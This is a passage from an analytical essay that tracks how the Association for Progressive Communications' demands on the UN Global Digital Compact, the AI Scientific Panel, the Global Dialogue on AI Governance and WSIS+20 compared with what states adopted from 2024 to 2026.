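| A commitment to stop using AI that is incompatible with human rights | A general commitment to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of technologies | Not met |
| Compulsory human rights and environmental impact assessments | A call on companies to carry out human rights due diligence and impact assessments | Partly met |
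| Gender equality in every part of the text | A separate principle on gender equality, but no mention of gender equality in the AI objective | Partly met |
| Follow-up through WSIS and the IGF | A role for both, plus a separate high-level review by the General Assembly | Partly met |
| Support for community networks | Investment in "local network initiatives" | Partly met |
| No new AI fund | No fund, but a request for financing options that consider one | Met for the time being |

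APC probably cannot take much credit for the last row, since governments had questioned the cost of the fund from the start. It clearly lost the argument over New York, where states asked the Secretary-General to propose a new coordinating office built on the Tech Envoy's office. States also did not adopt licences for AI or a halt to its development.

### APC's verdict

APC published its assessment on 28 October 2024 in an article by Alan Finlay and Valeria Betancourt, also available from the Press Council of South Africa as *How the Global Digital Compact is implemented will determine our future online*. They called civil society's response "cautious". They acknowledged positive outcomes but spent most of the article on the gaps, many of which they took almost word for word from the July brief. They found too little on encryption and anonymity, no restriction on technologies incompatible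 with human rights, and too little support for the UN human rights office, whose advice on technology would depend on voluntary funding. They also repeated points from both sides of the summer's argument, including the brief's concern about "centralisation and nationalisation" and the Forum's phrase about the failure of the "market-first model of connectivity".

The joint statement on adoption, which APC dates to 13 December 2024, gives more attention to what went well. ARTICLE 19, APC and 22 other signatories welcomed the consensus, the explicit application of human rights law to digital technologies, and the recognition of the multistakeholder model and the IGF. In the October article, Finlay and Betancourt had complained that states applied human rights inconsistently across the life cycle of AI. The December signatories accepted that states had committed to applying them throughout it,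 which is closer to the adopted text.

The signatories' main criticism was that states had not advanced existing norms and that the Compact could be misread as weakening them. In the July draft, for example, states promised to refrain from internet shutdowns and to keep any restrictions on access within the principles of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination. The adopted text kept the promise to refrain from shutdowns but dropped the principles. Earlier UN resolutions had gone further and condemned shutdowns, so a government under criticism might now prefer to quote the Compact. The signatories were less convincing when they wrote that the Compact "ignores" the environmental harm of technology. States did promise to minimise it, although they had dropped a June target of designing data centres and other digital infrastructure to reach net-zero emissions by 2050.

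Finlay and Betancourt also criticised governments in the South. They argued that these governments had not shown the capacity, "and perhaps even the political will", to form a strong enough alliance against digital inequality, and had not pushed for stronger language on digital exclusion. They cited the G77's response to community-led networks as an example. The Compact's wording is consistent with this account, as the July draft still used the term "community networks" but the adopted text used the vaguer "local network initiatives".

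Southern governments did ask for money, however. Speaking for the G77 and China at the Summit, Uganda's prime minister regretted that the Pact did too little on climate change to make developed countries provide finance and technology. The speech, reproduced in South Centre's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China on the Pact for the Future* (2024), did not repeat this complaint for digital technology. For connectivity, states planned to rely on "blended" finance, which mixes public and private money. Finlay and Betancourt were concerned that private investors could dictate the terms if Southern governments contributed nothing.

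South Centre's *Global Digital Compact Charting a New Era in Digital Governance* (2025) takes a more favourable view, describing the Compact as the first truly multilateral instrument to deal with digital governance comprehensively. It calls this "a remarkable step forward" for representation, coordination and reducing fragmentation, but also finds considerable confusion about how the Compact fits with existing UN processes. Finlay and Betancourt wrote that the Compact does not remedy fragmentation. On AI at least, later evidence supports them, because the South Centre itself still described global AI governance as fragmented in July 2026.

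By October 2024, the Tech Envoy's office was inviting organisations to endorse the Compact. Finlay and Betancourt wanted a clear distinction between validating the way states had drafted it and taking part in its implementation. The December signatories made a slightly different distinction, writing that neither supporting implementation nor endorsing the Compact should count as approval of the process, which they said had not meaningfully engaged with civil society. This left each signatory group free to endorse the text, although the same coalition had asked in July how anyone outside government could do so.

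## The UN's AI scientific panel and global dialogue, 2025 to 2026

When states adopted the Compact, they put off designing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). They began that work in January 2025, in talks led by the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page, outside organisations could submit proposals from 1 to 21 February.

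APC and IT for Change drafted one at a meeting they held in Johannesburg on 10 and 11 February. IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum's Submission to the UN Survey* lists Global Partners Digital, Derechos Digitales and Media Monitoring Africa as the other authors. All five belonged to the Global Digital Justice Forum, but the Forum's other members did not necessarily agree to every line.

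### The Johannesburg submission

The five groups wanted a panel of at most 50 people, ten from each of the UN's five regions. Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean would then have held 30 of the 50 seats. Equal shares are crude, since Eastern Europe, with 23 countries, would have had as many experts as Africa, with 54. But they would have guaranteed the South a majority without a dispute over the meaning of "balance".

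They also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules that would keep industry-backed members off the panel but still let it consult companies. Industry backing is hard to define because so much academic AI research relies on company money or computing power. The rules would have little effect if they defined it loosely, but a strict definition would exclude many of the people who know the most capable systems best.

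The panel was to gather evidence on labour, the environment and human rights as well as safety, and to recommend policies. The dialogue would take place within or alongside existing UN meetings such as the IGF, in line with APC's earlier objection to duplicate bodies. The groups also warned governments not to use either body as an excuse to delay regulation.

### The letter of April 2025

The first full draft of the resolution came out on 19 March. APC, six other organisations and three researchers replied in *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a letter dated 4 April.

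The signatories' main worry was that the draft split the panel in two. An Expert Committee would do the scientific work, and an Advisory Committee elected by the General Assembly would contribute to the results in an unspecified way. They feared that governments could use the Advisory Committee to "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings. They added that experts had little reason to work unpaid on a panel that was not truly independent. Unpaid work is normal for the scientists who write the UN's climate assessments, so I would not call it a flaw in itself, but it does favour people whose employers can spare them.

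The draft mentioned human rights once, in connection with the dialogue. The Tech Envoy's former office, ITU and UNESCO would support the work, but OHCHR had no defined role. The signatories also opposed holding the first dialogue in New York that September because of the risks to activists from the Global South, and suggested Geneva instead.

The April letter is hard to reconcile with the February submission on the purpose of the dialogue. In February, APC and its partners wanted the dialogue to inform common public standards for AI. In April, APC and its co-signatories opposed "intergovernmental negotiated outcomes", which they thought would duplicate work on AI in the General Assembly and other UN bodies. APC, Global Partners Digital and Derechos Digitales were involved in both texts, so different authorship does not explain the difference.

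The positions are compatible if the dialogue only collects evidence and opinions, and another body writes the standards. But the April signatories wanted the results to go to the IGF, which makes no decisions. In the bodies they listed as already working on AI, states negotiate among themselves, and NGOs would have even less influence. It would have been more consistent to demand negotiations that guaranteed NGOs access to the drafts and the meetings.

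### What states adopted

The UN's timetable lists eight more meetings among states after the stakeholder session of 2 April, and none for anyone else. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August. The table compares the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) with what APC and its allies wanted.

| Issue | Demands in February and April | Resolution 79/325 |
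|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 50 members, ten per region | 40 members, with geographic and gender balance but no regional quotas |
| Selection | Independence from governments | An open call; the Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints |
| Conflicts of interest | No industry-backed members; continuing disclosure | Full disclosure at nomination and throughout the term, but no ban |
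| Human rights | The foundation of both bodies, with a role for OHCHR | One of seven topics for the dialogue; no mention of OHCHR |
| Place | Geneva or another safe venue, alongside existing meetings | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027, then alternating, alongside existing meetings |
| Outcome | Common standards (February); nothing negotiated (April) | A yearly summary by the co-chairs, and negotiated "common understandings" from 2027 |

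The biggest gain was the removal of the Advisory Committee. States also made disclosure of conflicts a continuing duty, as the April signatories had asked. APC can claim only part of the credit, because the European Union's member states had votes and shared some of its aims. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the bloc had consistently prioritised the panel's scientific independence.

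The signatories got almost nothing on human rights. The phrase appears only once in the resolution, in connection with the dialogue, as it did in the draft they had complained about. States also limited both the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI.

The panel's funding rules are weaker than the five groups wanted in February, when they asked for arrangements that would stop donors from influencing the panel. States instead invited voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations, on condition that the contributions are public, so an AI company may help fund the panel that assesses its products.

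The panel's yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which rules out the recommendations envisaged in the February paper. Any agreement on policy has to come from the dialogue. In 2027 its co-chairs will hold talks among governments to settle "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, taking account of contributions from others. APC opposed this kind of negotiated outcome in April, although this one is mild because it will only feed into the 2027 review of the Compact and further discussions.

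### The panel and its preliminary report

The earlier consensus on the panel had broken down by the time the General Assembly appointed its members. Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, reports that the Assembly approved the 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. More than a third of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

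The journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chair the panel, briefed the General Assembly on 19 June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Ressa said that the members came from 33 countries. Because no nationality can have more than two members, seven countries have two each, and no single country dominates. However, ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* lists industry among the members' backgrounds, which those writing in February had wanted to avoid.

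Ressa acknowledged the influence of governments and of "a heavily industry-funded field" and said the panel had resisted it, though outsiders cannot easily check this. Bengio asked states to keep funding in-person retreats like the one in Madrid where members planned the report, so the panel already depends on donors for part of its work.

The panel's members chose seven themes for their working groups. One covers human rights, information and democracy, another labour and development, and a third security and the environment. The themes are close to the range of evidence that APC and its partners had requested, though states had not required that range. Outside groups still had no formal channel to the panel. Bengio said only that the panel might set up a way to consult experts and stakeholders.

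The preliminary report came out on 1 July, less than five months after the appointments. According to IISD, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio went further in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, telling Kawamori in an interview that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. Ressa had told the General Assembly to treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on it. The first full annual report is due in 2027.

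### What APC signed before the dialogue

APC's clearest contribution in 2026 was a letter of 16 April to the dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. APC was one of 32 signatories of *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked for:

- at least half of the speaking time for participants from outside government, in sessions where they and officials could answer each other directly
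- a civil society liaison to support the co-chairs, possibly including in drafting the summary
- background documents at least seven working days in advance
- help with visas and travel costs, and venues that people can reach safely
- published reports on how the organisers had dealt with each contribution

Here APC finally spelled out the "built-in mechanisms" it had asked for in May 2024, and an observer could check nearly every item afterwards.

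APC acted on the substance of AI policy through its coalitions. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) lists APC among its 25 members in a submission dated 7 May, and Global Partners Digital's *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (2026) names APC as a joint author. The coalition wanted human rights and gender equality to be a standing agenda item. It asked the dialogue to recommend "red lines" (uses of AI that governments should prohibit) and to set standards for the moratoriums on high-risk AI that OHCHR had called for.

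The coalition also argued for focusing on "lived realities, rather than hypothetical future risks". The harms it listed are real and badly neglected, including exploitative data work and AI-generated intimate images shared without consent. But the contrast is a poor one, because APC's own 2024 threshold for halting development addressed future harms, and the coalition's submission recommends precaution to prevent "irreversible harms". Two months later, the Scientific Panel's co-chair warned of catastrophe.

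APC's other coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum, made a separate submission on the same day, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). APC had confirmed that it belonged to both coalitions in *Intervention by the Association for Progressive Communications* (2025), a statement to a WSIS consultation the previous November. The Forum's submission does not list signatories, so it is weaker evidence of APC's own views.

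The Forum rejected voluntary safety commitments and wanted binding standards of public accountability, with compulsory risk assessments before high-risk systems are released and audits afterwards. It also proposed international public funding for a "CERN for AI", a network of research centres with a central hub, named after the physics laboratory that European governments fund jointly. APC had opposed a separate AI fund for developing countries in 2024, so either it had changed its position or it was willing to let the Forum make this proposal.

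The two submissions otherwise have a lot in common. Both invoke OHCHR's moratoriums, call for precaution and ask for half of the speaking time.

### The Southern joint statement

In July, the Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a much angrier text, republished by CIPESA (2026), an African digital-policy organisation. They wrote that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" and called for a global moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously endangers human rights. Their examples included autonomous weapons, spyware, social scoring and systems that recognise people's faces or other biometrics from a distance. They also wanted states to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations under which all countries share a duty but richer ones bear more of it. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reports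 that the Forum has 45 organisations and the Alliance has 26.

According to the statement, a handful of US and Chinese companies control "over 90%" of the world's AI data-centre capacity. The coalitions gave no source in the text and did not explain whether they were counting buildings, chips or electrical power, or what they meant by control. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites a RAND analysis in which US language models received about 93 percent of visits to the main AI sites in August 2025. That is a measure of model use, so it cannot support a claim about data centres. The concentration is certainly severe, but this statement alone does not establish the figure.

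### The first Global Dialogue

The dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, immediately before the AI for Good summit. According to an ITU circular, ITU and UNESCO coordinated it in a joint secretariat with the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Secretary-General's office. OHCHR was not part of that secretariat.

Speakers discussed AI's opportunities and effects, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights. Some raised points close to APC's concerns. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, pointed out that many countries lack the capacity to oversee AI at all. Linda Bonyo, who runs the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi, complained that debates on AI governance are too concentrated in Geneva. APC and its allies had spent two years defending Geneva's role against New York's, but travelling to either city is expensive for an activist from Nairobi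 and requires a visa.

Five civil society coalitions, including both of APC's, assessed the event in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the dialogue an important start, but found that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little voice and that discussion of human rights was uneven. They also found that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly, a problem the April letter had focused most on preventing.

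Their recommendations suggest there were also practical problems. They asked the secretariat to tell speakers when they were on the list, to make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead, and to help people from the Global South obtain visas. They also asked for a way to contribute for attendees who never got to speak. It is difficult to judge how serious these problems were without figures on speaking time or refused visas. The complaint about not getting to speak is nearly the same one that APC made about the Compact's consultations in May 2023.

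The coalitions called for the dialogue to lay the basis for "binding public accountability standards". The Global Digital Rights Coalition had now joined the Forum in a demand much closer to APC's February 2025 position than to the April letter. Their suggested red lines included biometric mass surveillance, AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and AI that enables lethal force. The dialogue can hardly address lethal force while states restrict its scope to non-military uses of AI.

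In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) described the dialogue as a rare opportunity at a time when international cooperation is shrinking. That is a fair reason for NGOs to keep attending, even though they have trouble being heard there.

### Did WSIS absorb the Compact?

Since 2024, APC had wanted governments to follow up on the Compact through WSIS, and the twenty-year review was its chance to get this. In comments on the first draft, APC endorsed a permanent mandate for the IGF and the paragraphs that would bring the Compact's commitments into the WSIS structure. It also wanted governments to treat AI and data as a continuation of internet policy, with the IGF as the main place for public participation in all three areas. By 10 December 2025, a week before adoption, APC had called the text "another strong draft" that needed only fine-tuning.

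States adopted the WSIS+20 outcome document by consensus on 17 December. They asked the UN agencies that work on WSIS to prepare a joint road map for carrying out WSIS and the Compact, and to submit it to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development in 2026. ITU quotes the road map's purpose as a unified approach that "avoids duplication", which is almost exactly APC's argument. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* adds that the agencies responsible for each WSIS action line must also link their plans to the Compact.

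The Compact and WSIS processes remain separate. IISD's *UNGA adopts outcome of high-level meeting on WSIS+20* reports that states kept the Compact's own high-level review in 2027 and only encouraged it to consider coherence with WSIS, whose next full review is in 2035. The AI bodies have even weaker ties to WSIS, since resolution 79/325 mentions neither WSIS nor the IGF. The dialogue took place in Geneva the same week as the WSIS Forum in July 2026, however. APC saw both "victories and shortcomings" in the WSIS+20 outcome.

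### The Secretary-General's call for oversight

Most recently, on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He was speaking at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, an idea similar to the Forum's "CERN for AI" but more modest.

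The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that states should use the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue for this work. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks, and to hold the companies that build them accountable. These proposals are closer than anything states have adopted to the licences and thresholds that APC suggested in May 2024.

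Guterres can propose a framework, but it would need governments' agreement. His deadline is in November 2027, after the second dialogue in New York. It falls during the General Assembly session in which states will review the Compact and may decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue.
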